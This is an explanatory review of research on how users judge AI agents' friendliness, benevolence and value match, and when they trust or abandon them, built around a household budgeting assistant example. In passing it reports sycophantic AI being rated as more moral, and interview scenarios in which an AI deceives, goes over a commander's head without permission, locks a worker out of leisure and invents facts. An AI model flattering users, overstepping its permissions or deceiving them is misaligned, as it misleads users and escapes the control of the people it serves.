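# How users judge whether an AI agent is friendly, and when they abandon one that disagrees with them

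## Friendliness, trust and abandonment: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system, such as a chatbot or household robot, that converses with people, advises them or acts for them. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how users judge these agents, how much they trust them and when they stop using them. Users may call an agent friendly because it is pleasant, because it seems to mean them well, or because it shares their views, and an agent can have some of these qualities but not others.

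Suppose an AI assistant manages the household budget of Marta, who hunts. It is always polite, pays her bills on time, notices when an insurer charges her twice and moves spare cash into savings. When she asks where to donate some money, it recommends two groups that campaign against hunting. Is the assistant friendly?

The assistant is certainly friendly in *manner*, which means being polite, pleasant and sociable, whatever its aims. *Benevolence* means aiming at the user's good, and a year of well-kept accounts gives Marta some reason to believe the assistant is benevolent. Her belief is *perceived* benevolence, and she could be wrong. *Value match* is how closely the values an agent shows resemble the user's, and on hunting the match is poor. Any of the three can change without the others. If Marta learns that the two groups pay the developer for every donation, she will doubt the assistant's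 benevolence, though she disagrees with the groups no more than before. If an update makes its messages curt, only the manner changes.

### Warmth and competence

Most research on judgments of friendliness began with people judging other people. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007), reduce the task to judging whether someone intends good or ill and whether they can act on that intent. They call the first dimension *warmth*, which includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and morality, and the second *competence*, which includes intelligence, skill and efficacy. In one study they review, which used 200 trait words, both dimensions predicted people's overall evaluations, with a weight of 0.58 for warmth and 0.42 for competence. People also judge warmth sooner than competence.

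One mean act outweighs a good deal of kindness, because observers put kind behaviour down to social pressure and know that even bad people can be nice when it suits them. A few blunders, by contrast, do little harm to a reputation for skill. This pattern may well not hold for AI agents. If it did, Marta would forgive a botched transfer more easily than one recommendation that looked ill-meant. But Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report that trust in an AI system falls quickly once people see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy.

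*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that people apply both dimensions to machines. It also reports that people judge a person who has acted immorally to be less competent, even while they say that character should not matter to job performance. Marta's view of the charities might likewise affect her view of the bookkeeping. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that people who see an AI as autonomous credit it with more competence and less warmth, so an agent that acts alone may start at a disadvantage.

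Warmth has two parts, sociability and morality. *Group virtue* (Leach, Ellemers and Barreto, 2007) found that the good traits people ascribe to their own groups fall into three distinct factors: competence, sociability (traits such as friendliness and likeability) and morality (honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness). When asked directly, participants said their group's morality was more important than the other two. *Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, 2021), in which the proponents of five competing models tried to settle their differences, kept the split between sociability and morality. One of the five models treats sociability as surface demeanour and morality as deep-level intention. A questionnaire that combines "friendly" and "sincere" into a single warmth score therefore can't show whether a high score means that Marta likes the assistant's tone or that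 she believes in its aims.

It is less settled whether shared views are part of warmth. Abele and colleagues allow for a separate dimension in some contexts, running from conservative to progressive beliefs. Marta's disagreement with the assistant about hunting would then be separate from how warm she finds it. But one of the models they reconcile defines warmth itself as fit with the perceiver's own values and goals. By that definition, the charity recommendation makes the assistant colder because it makes it less like her. Another of the models is accompanied by evidence that groups seem less warm when their values compete with the perceiver's. This research is about social groups and may not carry over to software, but it suggests that users may report political disagreement as coldness.

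### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of the psychology of trust in AI builds on a model that its authors wrote for supervisors and employees. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control what happens. Three beliefs about the other party feed this willingness:

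- *Ability* is skill within some particular domain. Marta can trust the assistant with bills and not with charities, and the question "do you trust it?" means little until someone adds "to do what?"
- *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any selfish profit motive. The authors' example is a mentor who helps a protégé with no reward for doing so.
- *Integrity* is keeping to a set of principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough: someone who pursues profit at any cost, and never wavers, has no integrity in this sense unless the person judging accepts that principle.

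Integrity is the closest thing in the model to value match, but it only requires the user to find the assistant's principles acceptable, not to share them. Marta might regard opposition to hunting as a decent principle that she rejects, or as an attack on how her family lives. The measured distance between her values and the assistant's would be the same in both cases, but the second view would ruin the assistant's integrity in her eyes. The model does not include a pleasant manner as a separate factor.

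Mayer and colleagues hold that the three beliefs can vary independently and that a shortfall in any one may undermine trust. They give the example of a manager who is generous to one employee at other people's expense. The employee has good evidence of the manager's benevolence towards her, but still has to wonder when the manager will turn on her too. They leave open whether she would trust the manager, and say that it depends partly on *propensity to trust*, a person's general readiness to trust others. They also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when there is little evidence of benevolence, and that benevolence gains weight with time. If so, Marta would take the December advice worse in her first month with the assistant than in her fifth year. Mayer and colleagues present these claims as propositions for others to test, and caution that they may not generalise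 beyond organisations.

It notes that an employee who thinks a new supervisor has similar attitudes will also perceive more benevolence in that supervisor. Value match and perceived benevolence are distinct, but a change in one can affect the other. If an experimenter varies only an agent's politics and trust drops, they still have to determine whether users objected to the politics or took them as a sign of ill will.

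Some philosophers argue that people cannot trust software, because trust requires a partner capable of good will. On this view, people merely rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is correct, people treat AI systems as things they can trust, and psychologists can study that. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Everett and colleagues also separate *performance trust*, the belief that a system works, from *moral trust*, the belief that it is good and sincere. The balance between them depends on the system. A meta-analysis in their review found that performance predicted trust more strongly for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. Marta's assistant is both a bookkeeping algorithm and a chatbot, so it is unclear which pattern she would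 follow.

### Two senses of "friendly AI"

In writing on AI safety the phrase "friendly AI" has a technical meaning that has little to do with courtesy. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used it for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He did not have in mind a machine with a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a reference page, reserves the capital F for this sense and adds that a Friendly AI need not be personable, compassionate or fun to be around. (Researchers dropped the term for "AI alignment" from around 2015.)

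In 2009, editors of LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* argued over whether good effects are enough to make an AI Friendly, or whether the definition should also require that the design make those effects very likely. Their test case was an AI that tosses a fair coin and destroys humanity if it lands heads. They disagreed about how the definition should treat this AI if the coin lands tails. One editor wanted the definition to exclude such luck. Another thought the impossibility of succeeding by luck should be argued for later, not assumed in the definition.

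Either kind of friendliness can occur without the other. A charming system with harmful plans is friendly only in the everyday sense. Myers and Everett set out the argument, known as the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so making the system cleverer would not help. A brusque system that reliably did people good would be Friendly in the technical sense but unpleasant to deal with. The technical sense also differs from benevolence as Mayer and colleagues define it, which is directed at one particular person. An assistant that declined to help Marta hide income from the tax office might be serving people in general well, but she might not feel that it was on her side.

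A Friendly AI could also contradict its users. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would choose whichever side produces fewer accidents, and so would disagree with one of the parties while serving what both care about. He concedes that he could not think of an interesting real issue that people argue in such purely practical terms. Hunting helps illustrate why. If Marta and the campaigners both want healthy deer herds, evidence might settle whether hunting helps, but it will not settle whether killing animals for sport is wrong.

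### What a study can measure

Researchers who ask how users respond to an agent have at least five outcomes to choose from.

| Outcome | Meaning | In Marta's household |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to be vulnerable to what the agent does | She agrees, on a questionnaire, that she would leave her savings to it |
| Reliance | Acting on its advice or leaving a task to it | She lets it move money and does not check |
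| Adoption | Starting to use it, or intending to | She installs it, or tells a survey that she would |
| Abandonment | Stopping use, with or without moving to another agent | She goes back to a spreadsheet, or takes up a rival product |
| Shutdown | Switching the agent itself off, for a time or for good | She disables it for everyone in the house |

How much a user relies on an agent depends on perceived risk as well as trust, so less trust does not always mean relying on the agent less or eventually abandoning it. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person compares her trust with the risk she perceives and acts only if the trust is greater. Marta may trust the assistant quite a lot and still check every transfer in the week the rent is due.

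Continued use is weak evidence of trust. People cooperate with parties they distrust when they have no alternative or when outside controls protect them, and Marta might keep the assistant because her bank supports no other. She might also keep it for the bills but never again ask it about charities, the subject they disagreed on. A log of her weekly logins would not show that she had stopped trusting it on that subject.

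Abandonment and shutdown differ in whom they affect. If Marta leaves, the assistant goes on working for her husband; if she shuts it down, he loses it too. She could therefore want to leave and think a shutdown unfair. Someone else could want a system switched off without ever having used it: Pauketat and colleagues cite work in which describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research altogether. (Shutdown also raises the question of what the agent does about it, which theorists have modelled in the "off-switch game".)

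### Stated intentions and observed choices

Researchers can ask people about some of these outcomes but have to observe others. A *stated intention* is what people say they would do, for example after reading a description of an agent like Marta's. An *observed choice* is what they do when the agent is real and the choice has consequences. A survey respondent can say "I would stop using it" with no effort, but actually stopping might take an evening of re-entering account details.

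Mayer and colleagues treat trust as an attitude, so measuring it takes a survey or something similar, but they say risk-taking has to be "measured in terms of actual behavior". They would count monitoring in reverse, so Marta's risk-taking score would drop each time she double-checks a payment.

People's stated trust in an AI system can be higher or lower than their behavior suggests. Everett and colleagues describe many cases of people who say they trust an AI system but don't use it. They also describe newer evidence of the opposite. In a cross-cultural preprint, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgments about as much on the advice of either. A survey about a disagreeing agent could therefore err in either direction, and no fixed correction would work for both. It could understate the loss of users if people say they trust the agent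 but then don't use it, or overstate the loss if they say they distrust it but keep taking its advice.

Behaviour also needs interpreting. When someone changes their mind after an agent's advice, some researchers take it as a sign of trust and others call it persuasion. Experimenters have also borrowed the *trust game* from economics, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Everett and colleagues point out that the game becomes odd with an AI as the second player, because an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does.

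Questionnaires can also hide differences between kinds of trust. One widely used scale of trust in automation combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score. Marta, who would strongly agree with the first statement but not the second, could get the same score as someone who mildly agrees with both.

### Two meanings of "disagreeable"

In ordinary English, a "disagreeable" agent could be one that is rude or one that holds opinions the user rejects. Here, an *unpleasant agent* has a cold or rude manner, and a *disagreeing agent* contradicts the user's opinions or values. An agent can be one without being the other. Marta's assistant is a disagreeing agent that is very polite, and another agent could be rude to her while endorsing everything she believes.

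If an experiment compares only a cheerful agent that agrees with a curt one that objects, researchers can't tell whether manner or opinion caused the difference in users' reactions. They should test all four combinations of manner and opinion, and ask users about each separately, because designers control the wording but not how people hear it. Some users will hear a courteous objection as hostile, and agreement can win an agent credit it doesn't deserve. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people saw *sycophantic* AI tools, those that agree with or flatter the user more than the facts support, as more intelligent and more moral.

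Psychologists also use "agreeableness" for a personality trait, and more agreeable users report greater trust in conversational AI. A study that recruits mostly agreeable people may therefore overestimate how well users in general tolerate an agent that disagrees with them.

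## Finding out what users mean by a friendly agent

Users who call an assistant friendly may be describing its manners, its concern for them or its opinions. The answer researchers get depends a good deal on their method, which can be an open question, an interview, a rating scale, or an experiment that changes what users believe about the assistant to see whether their judgment of it changes too.

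### Open questions

People answer open questions in their own words, so researchers learn what comes to mind before anyone has suggested "warm" or "trustworthy". In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 such answers from PRISM, an earlier survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries that included census-representative samples from Britain and the United States. Respondents imagined they were instructing an AI language model and wrote two to five sentences on the traits it should always have and the behaviour they did not want to see. Answers averaged 40 words.

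One researcher read all the answers and recorded which of about fifty values each one mentioned. She took the list from an existing framework based on a psychological theory of human values and made a few changes to suit chatbots. She scored a value 1 if the respondent wanted it, −1 if the respondent rejected it, and 0 if the mention was mixed. Truthfulness was the most popular value, with 49% of respondents asking for it. Helpfulness and friendship, which share a single code, came to 23%, and politeness to 22%. The most unpopular trait was influence on users' opinions, which 18% rejected and 1% wanted.

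Most people who asked for truthfulness wanted an AI that is "factual", "correct" or "accurate", which is closer to what Mayer and colleagues call ability than to good character. Marta's assistant could get every fact right while working against her. Only 9% asked for honesty, which was coded separately. The higher figure for truthfulness therefore does not mean that users care twice as much about truth as about friendliness.

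The friendship code covers several wishes. Some of the people counted in the 23% just wanted an AI that helps. Many asked for one that is "friendly", "kind", "patient" or "supportive", words that could describe its manner, its intentions or both. Some wanted it to notice distress and encourage the user to seek help. A few wanted a virtual friend, and others wanted an AI that protects humanity in general, which is closer to Yudkowsky's Friendly AI than to a friendly manner.

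About 15% of respondents mentioned whether AI should seem human, often when asking for warmth or kindness. Of these, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% did not. Some of those who did not wanted AI to keep its distance or not be too friendly, so a warmer manner would make the agent worse for them.

A second researcher coded a tenth of the answers independently, to check whether two people would read them alike. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale measured this with Cohen's kappa:

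κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two coders reached 0.49, which is moderate, and they understood some codes differently, including the friendship code. With 1,500 respondents, sampling error alone would move the 23% by about two percentage points either way, and a different coder could plausibly move it further. A language model that coded the same answers assigned values more freely than the human coder and produced higher counts.

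The largest weakness of open questions is that omissions are hard to interpret. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people may not mention qualities they already get. Chatbots are mostly polite, so the 22% measures how many people thought of politeness, and the share who would mind a rude agent could be much higher. Only two of the 1,500 respondents asked for loyalty, but the others might still object to a disloyal assistant.

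The results also depend on who is surveyed. In an exploratory analysis, men were about 12 percentage points less likely to ask for helpfulness or friendship, and people with graduate degrees were about 9 points less likely. A survey of male engineers might therefore underestimate how many users want a friendly agent.

Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, asked a narrower open question in an April 2026 survey of 200 US adults. The 89% who said they had dealt with an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent described what gave that impression, and the rest described what it would take to convince them. Two researchers developed a set of codes from the answers and agreed closely when they tested it on 30 answers. A language model then coded most of the remainder.

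The most common theme was skill in handling a conversation, which 36% of participants mentioned. Participants also mentioned humanlike communication (31.5%), awareness of the context (30%), empathy (27%) and unprompted help (25%). Only 3% mentioned being trustworthy. But participants had read a definition of social intelligence before they answered, and social intelligence is not the same as friendliness, since people can also use it to deceive others.

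### Interviews

Interviewers can ask people why they object to an agent, which is usually not possible in a survey. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people, including some who did not use language models, for about an hour each. She began with general questions about what these systems are and how people use them, and few interviewees complained of bad behaviour. When she asked directly how AI can be bad, all but two gave an example. She then showed them seven invented conversations, formatted to look like ChatGPT, in which the AI broke a moral rule.

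| What the AI did | Interviewees who called it bad | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Demoralised someone who had asked for a confidence boost | 16 of 28 | It hurt a person who was already down |
| Won a suspicious coin-toss game three times | 20 of 28 | Trickery |
| Went over a commander's head to his superiors | 20 of 28 | It acted without permission |
| Revealed that it used a person's chat history for its own improvement and profit | 6 of 28 | Lack of consent |
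| Insisted that a writer abandon logic | 25 of 28 | It argued and pushed |
| Locked a worker out of leisure activities until a deadline | 21 of 28 | Domination |
| Invented attractions for a holiday in Hawaii | 15 of 28 | Untruth |

Two complaints came up across the scenarios. Banks calls them *non-performance*, or failing to do the job, and *discordance*, or breaking social norms by being rude, aggressive or insincere. Discordance here does not mean disagreement. Users therefore seem to care a good deal about an agent's manner when it is bad, even though fewer than a quarter of the PRISM respondents asked for politeness.

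Interviewees' reasons for a verdict were often more informative than the verdict itself. In the first scenario, the AI tells a person who has had a rough day that people may find them exhausting. Some interviewees objected to the cruelty. Others complained that the AI had not given the encouragement the person asked for, or that software without feelings should not discuss someone's bad day. All of them might have marked the AI as unfriendly on a rating scale, but their complaints call for different changes. A gentler tone would satisfy those who objected to the cruelty and annoy those who consider sympathy from software fake.

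The scenario about chat history most closely resembles Marta discovering that her assistant's developer earns money from the charities it recommends. Six interviewees called the AI's behaviour bad, six called it good, and fifteen had mixed feelings. Some thought the user should have known better. No interviewee described the AI's behaviour as disloyal. If Marta reacted similarly, she might resent the arrangement without deciding that the assistant meant to harm her. She might also blame the company, as interviewees often blamed programmers for what the AI did.

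Interviewees were much harder on the AI that told a writer to give up logic. One said it was acceptable to suggest an approach but not to force it on someone. Many said they would stop using that model and find another, though these were only stated intentions about an invented conversation.

Interviews with 28 people can't show how common any of these reactions is in the population. The counts in the table also don't reliably show which offence is worst, because the scenarios differ in severity as well as in kind. A single analyst interpreted the answers. Conservatives were less likely to volunteer, so the sample leans liberal, which would be a serious problem in a study of political disagreement. None of the seven scenarios shows an AI that serves the user well while politely holding different values.

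### Rating scales

With a rating scale, researchers can compare many agents on the same questions, but respondents can only react to the items in front of them. Two scales from research on robots are in wide use. The Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, include a likeability scale made up of five pairs of words. Respondents place the agent between the two words of each pair, on a scale from 1 to 5:

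- Dislike to Like
- Unfriendly to Friendly
- Unkind to Kind
- Unpleasant to Pleasant
- Awful to Nice

*COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used all five pairs to measure how people see chatbots, so the scale is no longer used only for robots.

Carpinella and colleagues published the Robotic Social Attributes Scale in 2017. It measures how warm a robot seems separately from how competent it seems. Respondents rate how well each of 18 adjectives fits the robot. Six adjectives measure warmth, such as "happy", "social" and "compassionate". Six measure competence, such as "reliable" and "capable", and six measure discomfort, such as "scary" and "awkward".

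Neither scale has an item about whose side the agent is on or whether it shares the user's views. "Kind" and "compassionate" come closest to benevolence, but both could also describe a tone of voice.

Suppose Marta tries two new assistants for a month each. One greets her by name, jokes about her grocery bills and compliments her savings, but she suspects that it is steering her towards expensive credit cards. The other writes like a tax form. In its second week it notices that her insurer owes her a refund, and it keeps writing to the insurer until the money arrives. She rates both on the Godspeed likeability scale:

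| Item | Cheerful assistant | Terse assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike to Like | 3 | 5 |
| Unfriendly to Friendly | 5 | 3 |
| Unkind to Kind | 3 | 5 |
| Unpleasant to Pleasant | 5 | 3 |
| Awful to Nice | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

Marta gives the two assistants the same average score, but she rates the cheerful one highly for its manner and the terse one for its apparent benevolence. A researcher who reports only the average will conclude that she finds them equally friendly and will miss that different events would change each score. If an update made both assistants curt, the cheerful one would lose most of its appeal and the terse one very little. If Marta learned that both developers take commissions from insurers, the terse assistant's score would probably drop more, since she already suspected the cheerful one.

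In this example, Marta's answers to the individual items show the difference between the two assistants. They would not if she had circled 4 on every item for both, as a hurried respondent might well do. A third assistant could also average 4.0 because it told her that hunting is a fine tradition. To separate these cases, a researcher needs to ask directly about manner, intentions and shared views, and preferably add one open question about the reasons for the score.

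A questionnaire on benevolence is an obvious addition, but there is no standard one. Esterwood and Roesler (2026), in *Benevolence in Human-Robot Interaction*, compared several frameworks and found that all of them are basically about whether the agent intends good towards the person judging it. The frameworks differ in their level of analysis and in how they explain and measure judgments of benevolence. According to Esterwood and Roesler, the resulting instruments are not comparable, and researchers rarely acknowledge this.

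Marta might agree that the terse assistant "looks after my interests", hesitate over whether it "cares about me", and deny that it "is warm towards me". If three teams each used one of these statements to measure benevolence, they would reach three different conclusions about the same assistant. A reviewer who pooled their findings might then mistakenly attribute the differences to the users. Esterwood and Roesler propose that researchers audit existing measures item by item and agree on a simpler one. Until they do, anyone comparing two studies of benevolence has to read the items each study used.

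Some users may also doubt that an agent has intentions. Mathur and colleagues asked participants to rate statements about current AI agents from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that agents are pleasant and sociable scored highest, at 3.95 on average. The statement that they act with purpose and follow their own intentions scored lowest, at 2.94, with participants split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and neither. Many people thus find AI agents pleasant without being sure that they have intentions. They may find "does it mean you well?" an odd question and tick the middle of the scale, which the researcher could mistake for lukewarm trust.

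A favourable rating also doesn't mean that the person would use the agent. Mathur and colleagues described 12 situations to participants, including one in which an agent raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls. Participants rated how glad they would be that the service existed for others, and how likely they would be to seek it out themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first rating was 0.20 higher on average, and it was higher in all 12 situations. Part of the difference may be because some participants didn't need the service, since someone without an elderly parent has no use for a fall alarm.

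### Whose interests the agent serves

The best evidence that warmth depends on more than manner comes from *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023), which reports nine studies with 3,300 participants. It examines whether warmth depends on the *covariation of interests*, or how far the agent's goals and the person's go together. If Marta's assistant gains when she gains, their interests covary.

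In one study, 154 people rated real systems such as virtual assistants, game opponents and recommenders on 5-point scales. The more a system's interests seemed to align with people's, the warmer they rated it (regression coefficient 0.42). On average, they rated virtual assistants warmest, at 3.11, and game opponents coldest, at 2.66. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked a system might have rated it highly on everything.

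McKee and colleagues therefore varied the systems' interests in an experiment with 901 people. Some read about a system "designed to find it rewarding to help a partner win games", and others about one rewarded for beating its opponents, with similar pairs of descriptions for other kinds of system. The descriptions had only a small effect on perceived shared interests, which averaged 3.31 for systems rewarded for helping people with their goals and 3.15 for the others. Each extra point of perceived shared interests was associated with 0.56 more points of warmth. Multiplying the difference of 0.16 by 0.56 gives an indirect effect on warmth of about 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.18. So one sentence about an agent's goals makes people see it as slightly warmer, though the effect could be close to zero.

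The effect was much larger when participants had money at stake. In the last study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a game with an AI co-player. Each side started a round with 10 tokens and chose how many to give away, and every token given was worth five to the recipient. If a player gives *c* tokens and receives *d*, that player ends the round with

r = 10 − c + 5d

Each player ends with 50 tokens if both give everything and 10 if both keep everything. If only one gives everything and the other keeps everything, the giver ends with nothing and the other player with 60. Participants earned one cent per token.

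McKee and colleagues trained three kinds of co-player, whose rewards depended to a low, moderate or high degree on how well the human did. Participants read an explanation of this and then saw how the co-player behaved. Their initial warmth ratings for the three kinds averaged 2.26, 2.80 and 3.08. The kind of co-player accounted for about 9% of the variation in these initial ratings and 31% of the variation in ratings after two rounds of play. Participants who initially rated the co-player as warmer also gave more tokens in the first round, which cost them a few cents. Their first impressions of its competence made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

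These co-players seemed warm because they were generous, though none had a charming manner or political opinions. This suggests that people will call an agent warm when it appears to be working for them. By that standard, Marta should find her assistant fairly warm, since it saves her money.

The effect of the charity recommendation is harder to predict, because it depends on whether she sees a conflict between her interests and the assistant's. She might consider the donation a harmless suggestion, or she might think the assistant is working against her because her money would help to ban her sport. McKee and colleagues suggest that similarity, including values shared with an AI's developers, should also make the AI seem warmer, but they did not test shared values and leave the question to later research.

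### Priming

Priming means telling people something about an agent before they use it. If the agent stays the same but their judgments change, at least part of the judgment must come from what they believed beforehand.

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment in which Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and Maes had 310 people try an AI companion for mental health. They told one group that the agent cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Participants then talked to the agent for about half an hour. In each group, half used an agent based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

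The agents did not differ, but many people believed the descriptions they were given. Of the people told that the agent was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was malicious. The first group also rated the agent's mental-health advice as more effective. People can therefore come to see an agent as more benevolent without any change in its design, and this can lead them to judge it as more competent too.

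The low figure for malice has more than one possible explanation. Participants may have been inclined to see good in the agent, or half an hour of harmless conversation may have persuaded them that the warning was wrong. Liu suggested that the negative description prompted people to form their own opinion. If so, a rumour about Marta's assistant might do less damage than the developer fears, provided the assistant kept behaving well.

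People who believed the agent was caring wrote to it more positively, and it then replied more positively. The groups therefore had different conversations even though they started with identical agents, and their final ratings reflect both the belief and the more positive replies. The priming effects were larger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, which would make sense if GPT-3 adapted more to its users. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of belief could show everyone the same finished transcript, but participants would then be judging a conversation they didn't take part in.

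It is safer to compare everyone who heard one description of the chatbot with everyone who heard another, whether or not they believed it. People who accept that a chatbot is malicious may be more suspicious to begin with, so comparing only those who believed the description undoes the random assignment.

Priming studies show that a belief about an agent's motives can affect how people rate it, but not how often people form such beliefs unprompted. Marta's assistant came with no statement about its intentions, and she might not have wondered about them before the charity recommendation.

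### Do users equate friendliness with agreement?

If users meant only "agrees with me" by "friendly", we would expect them to ask for agreement when they describe the AI they want, and to find a courteous, helpful agent unfriendly as soon as it contradicts them.

The open answers give little support to the idea that users want an agent to agree with them. Some PRISM respondents wanted agreement, including one who asked for responses in line with their religious views, but 10% asked for a variety of viewpoints or sources. Mathur and colleagues developed codes for twelve abilities from their survey answers, and agreeing with the user is not one of them. Agreement therefore can't have been prominent in the answers they started from.

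The 18% who rejected influence on users' opinions are harder to interpret. Some wanted to make their own decisions. Others wanted AI to be unbiased, but one complained of a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and another of a "white male eurocentric" one. Each might see answers closer to their own opinions as more neutral. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked at 50 of the conversations PRISM participants had with language models. In one, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed factually correct replies as propaganda. People may sincerely ask for a neutral AI and still react badly when it disagrees with them, so researchers measure perceived slant separately.

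Anthis and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They had a language model write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot, and for most of them they told it to give the chatbot a particular behaviour. In some conversations the chatbot validated the user, for example by calling a feeling normal and justified, and in others it invalidated the user by criticising or dismissing what they thought or felt. Then 628 people in the United States, and later 3,646 people in four countries, read conversations and rated the chatbots.

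Invalidating chatbots scored lower on likeability in both studies. This fits the claim that disagreement makes an agent seem unfriendly, but the instructions for invalidation also called for trivialising the user's feelings, so readers may have disliked the contempt rather than the disagreement. Anthis and colleagues report no gain in likeability for validating chatbots, though there should have been one if agreement alone made a chatbot friendly. In the US study, validation also made readers less willing to rely on the chatbot for information.

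This evidence against the claim also has weaknesses. It is about validating users' feelings, which is different from sharing their opinions. The ordinary chatbots in the comparison probably did some validating too, since an automated check found validation in 57% of the conversations in which the chatbot had instructions for some other behaviour. The raters were also reading about someone else, and a person who finds it cloying when a chatbot tells a stranger that his feelings are normal may enjoy hearing the same about her own.

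The strong form of the claim is probably false. People who describe a friendly AI talk about kindness, patience and help, and those who object to an AI complain that it was rude, pushy or useless. Participants in McKee and colleagues' game saw warmth in co-players that had expressed no opinions. Agreement may still make an agent seem somewhat friendlier, or people may treat disagreement as a sign of bad manners or ill will.

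A researcher could test the weaker claim by giving everyone the same polite, competent agent and varying only whether its stated opinion matches the participant's. Participants would then rate separately how pleasant the agent is, whether it means them well, whether it shares their views and how friendly it is. If only the rating for shared views fell when the agent disagreed, friendliness would be independent of agreement. If the friendliness rating also fell, the ratings for pleasantness and good intentions would help show why. Participants might still avoid a disagreeing agent that they rated as perfectly friendly, so some experimenters let people choose their AI partner.

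## Measuring whether an agent shares a user's values

To test whether users care about an agent's values, researchers must first describe and compare the values of both. They often start with the ten basic values distinguished by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence here roughly means caring for the people close to oneself. An assistant that promotes this value is not necessarily benevolent towards its user, because it could urge her to be kind to her family while working against her.

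Respondents to Schwartz's Portrait Value Questionnaire rate, on a six-point scale, how much statements about ten values are like them. Their scores on these values make up a *value profile*. An agent's profile can come from its developers, who decide which values its messages should promote, or from its answers when researchers give it a questionnaire.

### Distance between profiles

The simplest way to compare two profiles is to take the difference on each value and average the differences. If *u* is the user's score on a value, *a* is the agent's score and *n* is the number of values, the average distance is

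d = (|u₁ − a₁| + |u₂ − a₂| + … + |uₙ − aₙ|) / n

Suppose Marta is choosing between two budgeting assistants, Ledger and Penny, and a researcher has scored all three on five values, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important).

| Value | Marta | Ledger | Penny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Security | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Benevolence | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Stimulation | 1 | 1 | 5 |
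| **Average distance from Marta** | | **1.0** | **1.0** |

Ledger differs from Marta by 4 points on tradition and 1 on benevolence, and Penny differs from her by 4 on stimulation and 1 on benevolence. Both have an average difference of 5/5 = 1.0. But Ledger clashes with Marta on tradition, which she cares about most and which is a large part of why she hunts, while Penny clashes with her on stimulation, which Marta rates lowest.

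A more elaborate formula may not help. Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, turn distances between personality profiles into a score from 0 to 1, and the same method works for values. They square the differences, add them up, take the square root, divide by the largest distance the scale allows and subtract the result from 1. Squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones. With five values scored from 1 to 6, the largest possible distance is √125, and both assistants get

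1 − √(4² + 1²) / √125 ≈ 0.63

The researcher could instead weight each difference by how much Marta cares about the value. Her five scores add up to 20, so Ledger's weighted distance is (6 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 20 = 1.4 and Penny's is (1 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 20 = 0.4. This separates the two assistants, but it assumes that Marta's low score for stimulation means she is indifferent to it. If she dreads excitement with money, she will mind a great deal if Penny moves her savings into volatile shares. The researcher would have to ask her whether she is indifferent to stimulation or dislikes it, and should in any case report the difference for each value separately.

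Distance scores also favour bland agents. An assistant that scores 3.5 on every value is at most 2.5 points from any user on each one, half the maximum difference of 5, so its match score can't fall below 0.5. An assistant with strong values can score anywhere from 0 to 1. If users prefer the bland assistant, they may like its moderation and not care about the match.

Rahman and Desai ran into this problem with personality. They had 150 US adults plan a day trip to New York with a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4o. Each participant used a version that showed low, medium or high levels of all five traits in a standard personality model: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Participants then answered two questions, on a 7-point scale, about whether they intended to adopt the chatbot in the coming months. Their ratings averaged 4.31 for the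 low version, 5.26 for the medium and 4.58 for the high, though the difference between medium and high was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

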